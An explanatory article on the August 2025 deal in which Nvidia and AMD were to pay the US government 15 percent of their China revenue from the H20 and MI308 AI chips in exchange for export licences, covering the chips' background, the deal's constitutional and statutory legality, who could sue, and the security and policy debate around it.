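# The August 2025 arrangement for Nvidia and AMD to pay the US government 15 percent of China chip revenue

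## What was agreed in August 2025, and how the chips came to need a licence

In August 2025 two American chip designers, Nvidia and Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), reportedly agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of their revenue from selling two artificial intelligence chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, to China. In return the companies received the government export licences they needed to ship the chips to Chinese customers.

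President Donald Trump described the deal with Nvidia at a news conference on 11 August. Most other details, including AMD's part in it, came from anonymous sources. In a filing later that month, which Capital Brief quoted, Nvidia wrote only that officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving the money and that the government had published no regulation requiring it. As far as the public record shows, the payment rested on conversations rather than on a formal government act like the licences.

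### Why the companies built weaker chips for China

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, controls exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the customer. BIS can grant a licence without relaxing the underlying control. It may approve applications case by case even where its stated policy is to presume refusal, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

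In October 2022 BIS placed controls on Nvidia's A100 and H100, two powerful AI chips. Nvidia responded with versions for China, the A800 and H800, that had slower links between chips (400 gigabytes per second instead of 600). BIS concluded that such chips still gave "nearly comparable AI model training capability" (quoted in Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), 2025).

BIS therefore changed the test in October 2023. The new rule was based on a chip's total processing performance, a measure of its arithmetic speed, and its performance density, which relates that speed to the chip's size. Under this rule, the A800 and H800 also needed licences. Neither measure included memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its memory.

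Nvidia announced the H20 the following month. It is a modified H100 with fewer processing cores, so it does less arithmetic per second, but it keeps HBM3, a fast type of stacked memory. The Congressional Research Service describes it as optimised for memory bandwidth and for inference, which means running a trained model rather than training a new one.

Memory bandwidth matters for inference because a language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed during training, from memory. If the weights take up 100 gigabytes and the model uses all of them for every token, a chip that reads 2 terabytes per second can read them 20 times a second. A single user then gets at most 20 tokens a second, however fast the chip does arithmetic. Arithmetic speed matters again when an operator serves many users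 together, because each reading of the weights is shared among them. Training also depends heavily on arithmetic speed, so a chip with fast memory but fewer cores is much less suited to training than to answering users' questions.

Chinese companies at first showed little interest in Nvidia's export chips, according to *Nvidia faces billions in costs due to new US rules*, a report by the German technology publisher heise. But in early 2025 they were reportedly ordering more H20s to run models from the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek.

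AMD's MI308 is a reduced version of the company's MI300X. Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes $800M haircut as US gov't cuts off China's AI GPU* describes both the MI308 and the H20 as chips designed specifically to satisfy the American limits.

### The licence requirement of April 2025

On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) or a combination of the two, as NVIDIA (2025) disclosed in a filing to investors. The new control therefore covered the feature that the 2023 test had left out. It applied to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, to a group of countries that the export rules label D:5, and to companies based in any of those places or with an ultimate parent there. The government's stated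 reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. On 14 April it added that the requirement would last for "the indefinite future".

BIS imposed the requirement through "is-informed" letters, which notify an individual company that it needs a licence for particular exports. AMD finished its first assessment of the requirement on 15 April, and its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to investors, confirmed that the requirement covered the MI308. The company expected to apply for licences but could give no assurance of getting them. A Commerce Department spokesperson then told Export Compliance Daily (2025), a trade news service, that the department was issuing licensing requirements for both chips "and their equivalents".

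Nvidia first warned of a charge of up to $5.5 billion, but in May it reported a charge of $4.5 billion for the quarter ending 27 April (NVIDIA, 2025). The charge covered excess stock and commitments to buy components. It was so large because Nvidia had designed the H20 mainly for China and had few other places to sell it. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the licence requirement began, about a tenth of its total revenue of $44.1 billion, and was unable to ship a further $2.5 billion. The $2.5 billion is lost revenue and the charge is a cost, so their sum would not be meaningful. Nvidia expected to lose about $8 billion in H20 revenue the following quarter.

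AMD's losses were smaller in dollars than Nvidia's. AMD (2025) recorded about $800 million in inventory and related charges for April to June, and an operating loss of $134 million. Without the charges, it would have made an operating profit.

### From the July promise to the August announcement

The government softened its position in July. In a mid-July blog post, NVIDIA announced that it was applying again to sell the H20 and that the government had "assured" it of licences. AMD disclosed a similar change for the MI308. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that the renewed H20 sales were linked to an agreement with China on rare-earth magnets (Associated Press, *‘We negotiated a little deal’*, 2025).

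Nvidia had an assurance but still no licence to ship the chips. On NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held that August, the company told investors that the government had begun reviewing H20 licence applications in late July.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on Wednesday 6 August. An administration official confirmed the meeting anonymously, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Transport Topics, *Trump Meets With Nvidia's Huang as Chip Tariffs Loom*. According to the report, Trump was preparing import tariffs on semiconductors at the time, and Huang wanted an exemption.

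Two days later, on Friday 8 August, the Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences. The Financial Times broke the news and reported that AMD's licences came through at the same time, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA, AMD Make Historic Deal* (2025). Nvidia later confirmed that it had received licences in August for certain customers. Five days after the first licences, Scott Kennedy, a China specialist at CSIS, pointed out on PBS News Hour's *Trump’s AI chip deal sparks legal questions* (2025) that the Commerce Department had given no sign of changing its mind about the risk it had identified in April.

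The Financial Times first reported the payment on Sunday 10 August. Bloomberg reported the same day, citing one anonymous source of its own, that Nvidia would share 15 percent of its H20 revenue from China, and AMD 15 percent of its MI308 revenue from China, as part of a deal to secure the licences (Lowenkron and Sasso, 2025, *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue*). According to the Financial Times, no American company had previously agreed to share revenue in exchange for export licences.

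Trump confirmed the main points of the story the next morning. He said Huang had asked him to ease the restrictions, and he had told Huang to "pay us as a country something, because I'm giving you a release". He said he had asked for 20 percent and Huang had talked him down to 15. He also called the H20 an old chip of a kind China already had.

News organisations differed on whether Trump had confirmed the arrangement for AMD as well as Nvidia. The Associated Press reported that he had, but Ruwitch (2025), in NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip*, noted that he did not mention AMD. The remarks quoted in AFP's *Trump says Nvidia to give US cut of China chip sales* (2025) favour NPR's account, since Trump told reporters "I released them only from the H20". At that point, the evidence that AMD would pay came from unnamed sources, including a US official who told Export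 Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025) that both companies would. AMD did not respond to reporters. Nvidia replied that it follows the government's rules, but did not confirm the 15 percent.

Some career staff at BIS, the office that had issued the licences, learned of the payment from the news, one BIS official told Export Compliance Daily. The staff included lawyers. A BIS official also told the publication that the licences did not list the payment among their conditions. Press accounts described the payment as made in order to obtain licences, but both can be true. A president can refuse to approve a sale until a company promises money, and the licence the company then receives can omit the promise.

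### What a share of revenue is

A revenue share is a payment of a fixed percentage of the money a seller takes in, before it subtracts any costs. Here the payment would be 15 percent of the revenue from licensed sales of the H20 or MI308 to China. On the $8 billion of H20 sales that Nvidia expected to lose in a single quarter, it would have been $1.2 billion.

The payment is a share of revenue, although some early coverage called it a share of "profits". On $1 billion of chip sales, the government receives $150 million whatever the chips cost to make. If they cost $400 million, the payment takes a quarter of the remaining $600 million. If they cost $900 million, the payment is larger than the entire profit. A tax on profit would shrink as costs rose and disappear when the company made no money. To receive as much per chip as it would without the payment, a company would have to raise its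 price by about 17.6 percent (1 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 1.176). Even at the old price, a seller with stock it had already written off would keep 85 cents of every dollar from sales it could not otherwise make.

The payment also differs from a licence fee or a fine. A licence fee covers the work of processing an application and does not normally rise with the value of the sale. A fine punishes a breach of the law. In July 2025, for example, the chip-design software company Cadence pleaded guilty to selling its tools to a Chinese military university and paid about $213 million in penalties. Nobody accused Nvidia or AMD of an offence in connection with the 15 percent.

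The 15 percent applied to export sales, and the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. A tariff is a tax on imports, and the White House later used one for its 25 percent charge on the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip. It planned to collect the money when the chips entered the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips*.

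The 15 percent arrangement gave the government no shares in either company. The government's receipts would depend on sales of one product line in one country, whereas the value of an equity stake would rise or fall with the whole business.

### The terms that nobody published

On 12 August the White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the Commerce Department was still working out the details (The National, 2025). By then the department had been issuing licences for several days. Neither the government nor the companies later published the terms that a written agreement of this kind would normally contain.

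The most important unknown is what law or promise Nvidia would have broken by keeping the money. The government published no regulation requiring payment, and according to the BIS official, the licences did not require it either. If the companies signed a contract, nobody has released it. The government's practical hold over Nvidia was probably its power to refuse the next licence.

No one identified the account that would receive the payments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 13 August that the revenue would go towards paying down the national debt, according to a summary by investingLive (2025), a financial news site. His statement left open which agency would collect the money and under what authority. No one gave a payment date either, so the money might have been due when a chip shipped, when the customer paid or at the end of a quarter.

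It was also unclear what counted as "revenue". The anonymous official spoke of "total revenue", which suggests a figure before costs but leaves open how to treat discounts, returns, and servers in which the H20 is only one component. Nor was it clear which sales counted as sales "to China". The April licence requirement covers Chinese-owned companies outside China, so a sale to the Singapore office of a Beijing firm could need a licence without being a sale "to China" in the ordinary sense.

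Trump announced no end date for the arrangement. The licence requirement had no end date either, so Nvidia and AMD would need the government's permission for as long as they wanted to sell these chips in China. Nothing public indicated whether the government's share would stay at 15 percent.

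## Whether the payment was lawful

The main constitutional objection to the 15 percent arrangement rests on one sentence, the Export Clause: "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." To win on that sentence, a challenger would have to establish five things:

1. The clause forbids every tax on exports, including a tax on revenue from export sales.
2. The payment is a tax and not a user fee, which is a charge that pays for a government service and matches its use.
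3. Chips made in Taiwan and sold to China count as exports "from any State".
4. The clause binds the president as well as Congress.
5. The companies' agreement to pay does not make the tax lawful.

The government said little to defend the legality of the payment. In August 2025 Leavitt, the White House press secretary, said that the Commerce Department was still working on the "legality" of the payment, according to PC Gamer's *White House says it's still working on the legality*. Outside lawyers and policy analysts, including some who thought the payment unlawful, offered more detailed defences.

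### How far the ban on export taxes reaches

The southern states did most of the exporting in 1787 and feared that a national government would tax their crops, partly as a way of attacking slavery. The historian Joseph Thorndike said on the Tax Notes podcast *The Nvidia Deal and Taxing Exports* that the Constitutional Convention considered banning export taxes on only some goods but chose a complete ban to reassure the South.

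The courts have read the clause just as broadly. *United States v. International Business Machines Corp* (1996) concerned a tax on premiums that American businesses paid to foreign insurers, whether or not the insured goods were exports. IBM paid the tax on policies covering shipments to its foreign subsidiaries, then sued for a refund and won. The Supreme Court held that the clause forbids even a general, non-discriminatory tax when it falls on goods in the course of export. It also cited a 1923 case in which it had struck down a tax on the sale of baseball equipment because ownership passed when the goods began their journey abroad. The 15 percent payment is very similar to that tax because it is a share of the revenue from export sales.

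Clark Packard, a trade policy researcher, nevertheless told Reason's *Trump Administration Plans To Tax More American Companies on Overseas Sales* that the deal was probably legal. He cited *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), in which the Supreme Court let the government collect ordinary income tax from a company whose business was exporting. Ilya Somin, a law professor, made a stronger argument in reply in an essay for the Cato Institute, where Packard also works. The tax in *Peck* was lawful because it treated export income like any other income, whereas the 15 percent applied only to the two companies' chip sales to China. The 15 percent was also a share of revenue, while the tax in *Peck* fell on net income.

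### Tax or user fee

The Supreme Court first allowed a fee on exports in *Pace v. Burgess* (1876). Congress had taxed manufactured tobacco at up to 32 cents a pound but exempted tobacco meant for export. To claim the exemption, a manufacturer had to buy a stamp for each package, at first for 25 cents and later for 10. A Virginia manufacturer sued to recover what he had paid for stamps and lost. The Court noted that the price of a stamp did not depend on the amount or value of the tobacco in the package, and that it was not excessive given what the government spent to stop people from evading the tax by pretending to export. But the justices warned against "the imposition of a duty under the pretext of fixing a fee".

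In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp* (1998), the Supreme Court held that the harbour maintenance tax failed that test. Shippers paid 0.125 percent of the value of their cargo into a fund for port upkeep. The government called this a user fee. The justices unanimously disagreed, because a fee on exporters has to "fairly match" their use of the service, and the value of a cargo is a poor guide to the harbour services its owner uses. Those depend on the size of the ship, how long it stays and whether the channel needs dredging. The government cited an earlier case in which the Court upheld a 1.5 percent fee on awards from an international claims tribunal, but that case concerned a different and less strict part of the Constitution.

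The 15 percent payment does worse on this test than the harbour tax. Suppose Nvidia applies for one licence to sell $10 million of H20s and another to sell $1 billion. Officials have to examine the chip, the buyer and the intended use in each case. The larger application may take more work, but hardly a hundred times as much, while the payment rises from $1.5 million to $150 million. The rate is also 120 times the harbour rate. The harbour money went into a fund for ports, whereas Bessent had earmarked the chip money for the national debt.

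Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was a standard tax under another name. Erik Jensen, a law professor who has studied the history of the Constitution's Export Clause, told Fortune that he did not see how anyone could call the payment a user fee.

The government could answer that the licence itself is the benefit, and that its value to Nvidia rises with the number of chips sold. The tobacco manufacturer's lawyers made a similar complaint in 1876, when they called the stamp a purchase of "the privilege of exporting". The Supreme Court upheld the charge because it saw the stamp as payment for administering an exemption, not for permission to export. If permission to export counted as a service, Congress could turn any export tax into a fee by requiring permission first.

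### Chips that never enter a US state

Nvidia and AMD design their chips in the United States, but Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company makes them. According to Reason, the H20 and MI308 were made mainly in Taiwan, with some made in Nanjing, China. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai has not left any US state, and Packard thought this gave the deal a further legal defense.

Peter Harrell, a former White House official, thought the payment was probably unlawful, but he outlined the government's defence on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Egan and colleagues, 2025). The government would argue that the chip is exported from Taiwan, and that the design, which leaves California, is intellectual property and not an "article".

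The export licence requirement does not show that a chip left from a state, although a challenger could cite it as evidence that the United States itself treats the sale as an export. Export-control law covers more than the clause does. According to the Congressional Research Service, BIS also controls shipments from one foreign country to another, and foreign-made goods that contain more than a minimal amount of American content.

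Even Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, acknowledges that some cases confine the Export Clause to goods shipped from American soil, although the Supreme Court has never squarely decided the point. The goods in the tobacco, IBM and harbour cases all started in the United States. The objection that the clause does not cover H20s shipped directly from Taiwan is therefore serious and may well succeed. It would not protect a charge on chips that passed through the United States on their way to China, a route the government later required for the H200.

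### The president and the companies' consent

Packard also argued that Article I, Section 9 restricts Congress, while the president imposed this charge. He added that a president imposing taxes raises a more basic separation-of-powers problem, which he set aside when he called the deal probably legal.

Packard's reading has some support. In 1901 the Supreme Court described the clause as "a restriction on the power of Congress". But the clause does not name a branch of government, and Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in 1827 that "the United States are forbidden" to tax exports. The Court quoted both passages in the IBM case. It may have referred to Congress in the older cases only because Congress is the branch that can tax. Even if Packard is right about the clause, the president would still need to get the power to tax from somewhere.

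A stronger defence is that the companies consented, since a company can give money to the Treasury and a gift is not a tax. The Tax Policy Center suggested that Trump and the companies might be trying to avoid the constitutional ban on export taxes by implying that the payments were voluntary. It doubted that they were voluntary if the companies could not get licences without agreeing to pay. Somin objected that a government able to tax by agreement could demand extra taxes in return for protecting a company from foreign attack or criminals.

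How a court would treat consent depends partly on unpublished facts. The licences reportedly did not mention the payment, which helps the government. But by Trump's own account he demanded money in return for a "release", and if that was the bargain, consent is a poor defence. Harrell also warned that outsiders did not know what Nvidia had promised. The promise might have been a condition of the licence or something quite different, such as a pledge to spend the money on American factories.

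### The ban on licence fees

The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), the 2018 statute under which BIS issues licences, provides that "no fee may be charged in connection with" an exporter's application for a licence or other authorisation. The ban covers filing the application, BIS's handling of it and BIS's "consideration" of whether to approve it (50 U.S.C. § 4815(c)). The rule has no exception for large transactions and applies wherever the chips were made.

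It would be awkward for the government to argue that a share of revenue is not a "fee." It could say that the word means a charge for handling paperwork, not a percentage of later sales. But the less the payment resembles a processing charge, the more it resembles a tax, and the Export Clause bars taxes on exports. If the government called the payment a user fee to escape the Export Clause, it would be describing it as a fee, which the statute forbids.

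The meaning of "in connection with" is also uncertain. The money would fall due after a sale, perhaps months after BIS had approved the application, so a court could read the ban as covering only charges for the review itself. In analysing the later 25 percent tariff on the H200, the Congressional Research Service considered it arguable that the ban also covers a charge imposed under another statute but tied to an export licence. It found no court decision interpreting the provision and was cautious about predicting the result. For the H200 tariff, the government could at least cite a separate tariff law.

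Harrell found it very hard to reconcile a payment demanded in return for a licence with section 4815(c), which bars fees in connection with the "consideration" of a licence application. By Trump's account, he settled the price while deciding whether to allow the exports, which is "consideration" in any ordinary sense. This seems to be the most direct legal objection to the 15 percent payment.

Getting a court to hear a challenge to the payment is harder. ECRA excludes BIS decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual route for challenging a federal agency. Dong argues that courts can still step in when an agency breaks a clear and specific prohibition in its own statute. She notes that the plaintiffs in two earlier challenges to BIS's authority could not identify such a prohibition.

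### No act of Congress

The Constitution gives Congress the power to tax. Somin and Dong argue that Congress never authorised the 15 percent payment, which would make it unlawful even without the Export Clause.

The Supreme Court strengthened that argument on 20 February 2026 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had imposed tariffs on imports from most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president "regulate" imports and exports during an emergency. The Court held by six votes to three that the law does not authorise tariffs. The majority wrote that the framers "did not vest any of the taxing power in the Executive Branch", as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Somin was co-counsel for some of the businesses that won.

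The case concerned import tariffs and a different statute, so it did not decide whether the chip payment was lawful, but its reasoning carries over fairly easily. If a power to regulate trade does not include a power to tax it, a power to license exports probably does not either, and ECRA goes further by prohibiting fees outright. According to the official summary of the decision, the majority also said that reading "regulate" to include taxation would make the emergency law partly unconstitutional, because that law also covers exports. The president exercises that law's powers, so the remark also counts against Packard's suggestion that the Export Clause leaves presidents free to tax.

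One defence of the payment is that if the president may ban H20 sales altogether, he may also allow them at a price. Eric Talley, a law professor at Columbia, told Fortune that a ban on exports is economically the same as a tax of "infinity percent", which makes a 15 percent charge the milder measure. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about imports, holding that tariffs are different "in kind, not degree" from powers to compel or prohibit trade because tariffs raise revenue.

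The closest precedent supporting the government is a 1976 decision, described by the Congressional Research Service, that let the president charge licence fees under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. But Section 232 covers imports and explicitly mentions duties.

### Who could sue

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing. The plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury, or face one soon. The challenged conduct must be the cause of that injury, and a ruling must be able to remedy it.

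Nvidia and AMD would have the easiest case if they paid. IBM and United States Shoe both paid first and then sued for refunds. About 4,000 similar cases over the harbour tax were waiting in the Court of International Trade by the time the Supreme Court ruled. But the chip companies had little reason to sue. As Harrell put it, Nvidia could keep 85 percent of its revenue from selling the chips in China or have no revenue there. If Nvidia won, the government could refuse the next licence. For this reason, Somin expected no early challenge, and he thought the companies might also fear other retaliation from the White House.

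Nvidia told investors in an August 2025 filing that a demand for 15 percent of its H20 revenue "may subject us to litigation", as quoted in Capital Brief's *Nvidia warns Trump's demand for 15% H20 revenue cut risks litigation*.

Harrell thought another exporter was more likely to sue. He told Export Compliance Daily that a suit would eventually come if the government made such fees routine. A company that applied for a licence and was told to pay 15 percent would have an injury of its own and no deal to protect.

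It is less clear whether competitors could sue. Somin thought that chipmakers still barred from China might be able to sue over the disadvantage. Dong lists many more possible plaintiffs, including Huawei, cloud companies that rent computing power to Chinese customers, and American AI developers whose Chinese rivals would get the chips. These companies would have difficulty challenging the payment because the harm to them comes from the licences. Dong argues that Trump would not have granted the licences without the money, so the harm follows from the illegal condition. A court might accept that argument, but it might also strike out the payment and leave the licences in force, which would not help the competitors.

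States could argue that the payment reduces their tax revenue. A state such as California taxes a share of a company's net income. If the state let Nvidia deduct the payment, the state's tax on the chip sales would fall in the same proportion as Nvidia's profit on them. The government would reply that Nvidia would have had no sales to tax without the deal. Ordinary taxpayers have a much weaker claim, since the payment would bring money into the Treasury and a general complaint that the government is breaking the law does not give anyone standing.

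Shareholders who sued the government would face the same reply as the states, because a company that keeps 85 percent of new revenue may well be richer for the deal. They can sue the company instead, as two Nvidia shareholders did in Delaware on 14 January 2026 (Montgomery 2026, *Nvidia Sued In Del. For US 'Tax' On Chip Deal With China*). The two asked for company records about agreements to pay the Commerce Department a percentage of chip sales to China, but did not ask the court to cancel the payments. They alleged possible conflicts of interest and unlawful agreements. The Congressional Research Service, which links the suit to the later 25 percent scheme, reports that they relied on ECRA's ban on fees.

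Shareholders often use a request for records to prepare a larger case. An Intel investor went further in March 2026 and sued the company's chief executive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the Commerce Department over the government's purchase of a 10 percent stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* (2026). The Nvidia records case was the only suit over the chip payments that the Congressional Research Service described in its analysis of 23 March 2026. Its lawyers concluded that if nobody with standing sues, Congress's response may decide in practice whether a president can make such arrangements.

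## Whether permission to export should carry a price

Many critics thought the payment made no sense as security policy, whether or not it was legal. In a Reuters report carried by TechCentral, Geoff Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that the government should not allow H20 sales to China if they are a security risk, and he saw no reason for "this extra penalty on the sale" if they are not. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) called the choice "all-in or all-out".

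The administration mainly replied that the chips were harmless. That answers the accusation that it was selling national security, but makes it harder to explain why Nvidia should pay.

### If the chips are dangerous

Paying the government a share of revenue does not change what a chip can do or who uses it. In the discussion published by Rozenshtein and colleagues, Harrell said that taking 15 percent of the revenue did nothing about a security threat. A government worried about the H20 could instead require Nvidia to weaken it further or restrict who may use it.

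However, the dilemma treats risk as all or nothing, while governments often accept some risk in return for something else. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment allowed in the same discussion that some sum of money might justify the sale. In theory, the government could set a charge for each chip equal to the harm it expects the chip to do. If a $10,000 chip were expected to do $3,000 of damage to American security, a $3,000 charge would stop any sale worth less than $3,000 to Nvidia.

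Nobody is known to have set the 15 percent rate that way. Trump said he first asked for 20 percent and settled for less, and AMD reportedly got the same rate for a different chip. The sum was also small. The Tax Policy Center cited a Wall Street estimate of about $2 billion. Winter-Levy spoke of hundreds of millions, although 15 percent of the roughly $15 billion in lost sales he mentioned would be more than $2 billion. He thought a sum would have to be far larger to justify the sale. Scissors told the Associated Press that risking security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget".

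Trump avoided this problem by calling the H20 "obsolete". Bessent went further, saying in a television interview that "there are no national security concerns here" and that the H20 was "four, five, six levels down the chips stack", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s Pay-For-Play Chips Deal Generates Alarm and Optimism* (2025). The administration also argued that the risk was minimal because Nvidia had already sold the chip widely in China, according to Reuters' *Taking 15% Cut of Nvidia's China Sales Creates New Risks* (2025).

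But the H20's value to China depends more on what Chinese companies could get instead than on its rank among Nvidia's products. Janet Egan, a former Australian official who works at the same think tank as Gertz, said that China could not make an equivalent chip, partly because other export controls keep it from getting the fast memory. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, and 19 others wrote to Lutnick that the H20 was "a potent accelerator of China's frontier AI capabilities". Nvidia called the letter "misguided", according to Fudzilla.

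Some evidence favours the administration. Gordon (2025), in *U.S.-China chip war*, wrote that Huawei's AI chips compared favourably with those Nvidia sold in China. Chatham House opposed the payment but doubted that the H20 or MI308 would transform China's prospects. The two sides may partly be addressing different questions, one about chip quality and the other about supply. Huawei could match the H20's performance and still make too few chips, in which case even older imported chips would help China. Winter-Levy cited the administration's own estimate that Huawei could produce about 200,000 AI chips a year, a small fraction of Nvidia's output.

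### If the chips are safe

If Trump and Bessent were right about the H20, the licence requirement no longer served its stated security purpose, and the government would be charging Nvidia to lift it.

Harrell thought Trump had accepted the arguments for selling the chip and then seen a chance to take a share of the revenue. The best defence of the charge is that it raises money without preventing much trade, because Nvidia gains from selling written-off chips even after paying 15 percent. Harrell noted that an additional H20 cost little to make, and that Nvidia's margin would stay high even if it absorbed the whole payment. Reuters reported that analysts at the research firm Bernstein expected the payment to cut gross margins on the China-bound chips by 5 to 15 percentage points, but Nvidia's and AMD's overall margins by only about one point.

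Harrell also repeated the businessman Mark Cuban's point that progressive Democrats had tried for 20 years to get more tax out of big technology companies and failed, while Trump might have managed it in one meeting.

This defence is weaker for newly made chips, which cost money to produce, and for buyers who have alternatives. The Tax Policy Center expected the charge to make American chips less competitive in China and to encourage smuggling and sales through middlemen. The economic case also does not justify charging two companies a rate that one of them negotiated with the president. A tax on unusually large export profits could at least apply to everyone who earned them, if the Constitution allowed it.

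The government might also have had reason to withhold a harmless chip so that it could bargain with Beijing over its release. Lutnick had already linked the renewed sales to rare-earth magnets. But if China had supplied magnets in exchange for the H20's release, that was no reason to charge Nvidia as well.

### Keeping China on American technology

Nvidia and the administration also argued that selling the chips would help the United States. Their case concerns the "tech stack", the layers of technology that an AI product depends on, from the chip through the programming software to the model. Developers who write code for Nvidia's chips have to rework it to use Huawei's, and most have little reason to do so as long as they can buy from Nvidia. If the United States cuts them off, they move to Huawei, which then has the customers and income to improve its products and sell them abroad.

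Lutnick said the aim was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack", Gordon reported. Bessent said he did not want Huawei to build a "digital Belt and Road", a reference to China's overseas infrastructure programme. Nvidia told the Associated Press that America should not repeat its loss of leadership in 5G mobile networks. The company later said that every licensed sale would benefit the US economy, according to Fortune (2025).

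According to Winter-Levy, critics of the sales replied that China had already decided to build its own chip industry and was spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on it, and that a few more Nvidia chips would not change that decision. Egan proposed renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres owned by trusted American firms, so that Chinese developers would stay on American technology and the United States could cut off access if relations worsened. But Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, called Chinese companies' existing use of overseas data centres a "gaping loophole" in Gordon (2025), *Nvidia and AMD’s ‘special treatment’ from Trump is shaking up*.

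Even if Nvidia is right, its argument is a reason to allow the chip sales but not to charge for permission. If the United States gains each time a Chinese developer chooses Nvidia over Huawei, it loses by imposing a charge that raises Nvidia's price. The logical policy would be to let Nvidia sell the H20 as cheaply as it liked.

### A government that profits from approval

Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, asked whether the US government was now "financially motivated to sell AI to China", according to Quartz. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, similarly warned against a precedent that "incentivizes the government to grant licenses" for technology that would improve China's AI. The Tax Policy Center said that the government would share in the sales without bearing any business risk, and might favour its partners over their competitors.

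One reply is that the government already had a financial interest in exports, because it taxes companies' profits. Suppose Nvidia sells $100 of chips that cost $50 to make. At the full corporate tax rate of 21 percent, the government collects $10.50. With the 15 percent payment, and assuming Nvidia can deduct it, the government collects $22.35. The payment therefore roughly doubles an existing interest. It also differs from corporate tax in that the president negotiated it while deciding whether to approve the exports.

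The money was probably too small to sway the government as a whole, and the officials who review licences did not stand to gain from it. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that no one had consulted BIS about the deal. This is only partly reassuring, because the decision to release the H20 had moved from those officials to the president, who was publicly pleased with the price.

### What Beijing and American companies learn

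Reuters reported that before August 2025, companies could not pay to get around export controls, however much money they were losing. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House China committee, said the payment signaled to China and America's allies that security principles were "negotiable for the right fee". Liza Tobin, a former National Security Council official, said Beijing "must be gloating" and asked whether Lockheed Martin would next sell F-35 fighter jets to China for a 15 percent commission.

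Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth College, told Gordon that the deal was "ruinous for a functioning export control regime". She saw it as a sign that the United States was deciding what to ban on political whim rather than on a careful estimate of the effect on Chinese military power.

Beijing, however, already knew that export controls were negotiable. Earlier in 2025 the United States had restricted exports of chip-design software and aircraft parts to China, then eased those restrictions in trade talks. In July it had linked sales of the H20 chip to China's supply of rare-earth magnets. The payment was news mainly to American companies, which learned that they might be able to buy a licence themselves.

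Bessent called the deal unique for the moment but added, "now that we have the model and the beta tests, why not expand it?" NewsNation's *Trump’s China deal on Nvidia, AMD AI chips prompts security concerns* reported that the White House had said the day before that more such deals were possible. Gary Hufbauer of the Peterson Institute for International Economics feared that officials would describe more and more goods as matters of national security, require licences for them and grant the licences to companies that contributed. Hendi Susanto, a portfolio manager at the investment firm Gabelli, told Reuters that a payment could be either "a burden" or "a lifeline" for exporters who would otherwise lose the Chinese market.

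Other analysts expected the deal to remain a one-off. Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, predicted that opposition from Congress, the media and the bureaucracy would discourage any further weakening of the controls. But Trump soon announced that he would let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers in return for 25 percent, up from 15 percent in the August deal, as MeriTalk reported. The new deal was still within the chip industry.

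### Why allies would hold back their own sales

The United States cannot on its own keep advanced chipmaking out of China. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print the smallest chip features, and Japanese and South Korean companies also provide essential equipment and parts. Washington spent years persuading their governments to restrict sales to China. Each government would prefer the others to bear the cost, because its own companies lose revenue they could have spent on research.

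Egan argued that the payment undermined Washington's case for asking allies to give up sales for the sake of security, because the United States was now allowing sales to China and taking a share of the revenue. Mario Morales, an analyst at the research firm IDC, asked why other companies should not also "pay to play". Chatham House thought Washington would find it harder to make credible demands in future.

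Triolo was less worried, because Japanese and Dutch officials had resisted close alignment with the American controls even under Biden. He expected allies to welcome a retreat. So the payment did not create their reluctance, but that reluctance suggests they would use a good excuse to relax their own rules. Miller thought everyone involved would hesitate to disrupt a complex coalition when the results were uncertain. These were all predictions from the first days after the announcement. Miller's caution seems reasonable, because an ally that sold more equipment to China would still risk American retaliation, whatever it thought of the Nvidia deal.

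### What Congress did

Some critics objected to the sales, some to the payment and some to both. The Pottinger letter opposed the sales before anyone had reported a payment. So did five Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, who expressed "grave concern" to Lutnick on 28 July, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Top Senate Democrats Sound Alarm on Administration’s Decision to Resume AI Chip* (2025). Dropping the 15 percent would not have resolved these objections. Chatham House was more concerned about the precedent than about the chips.

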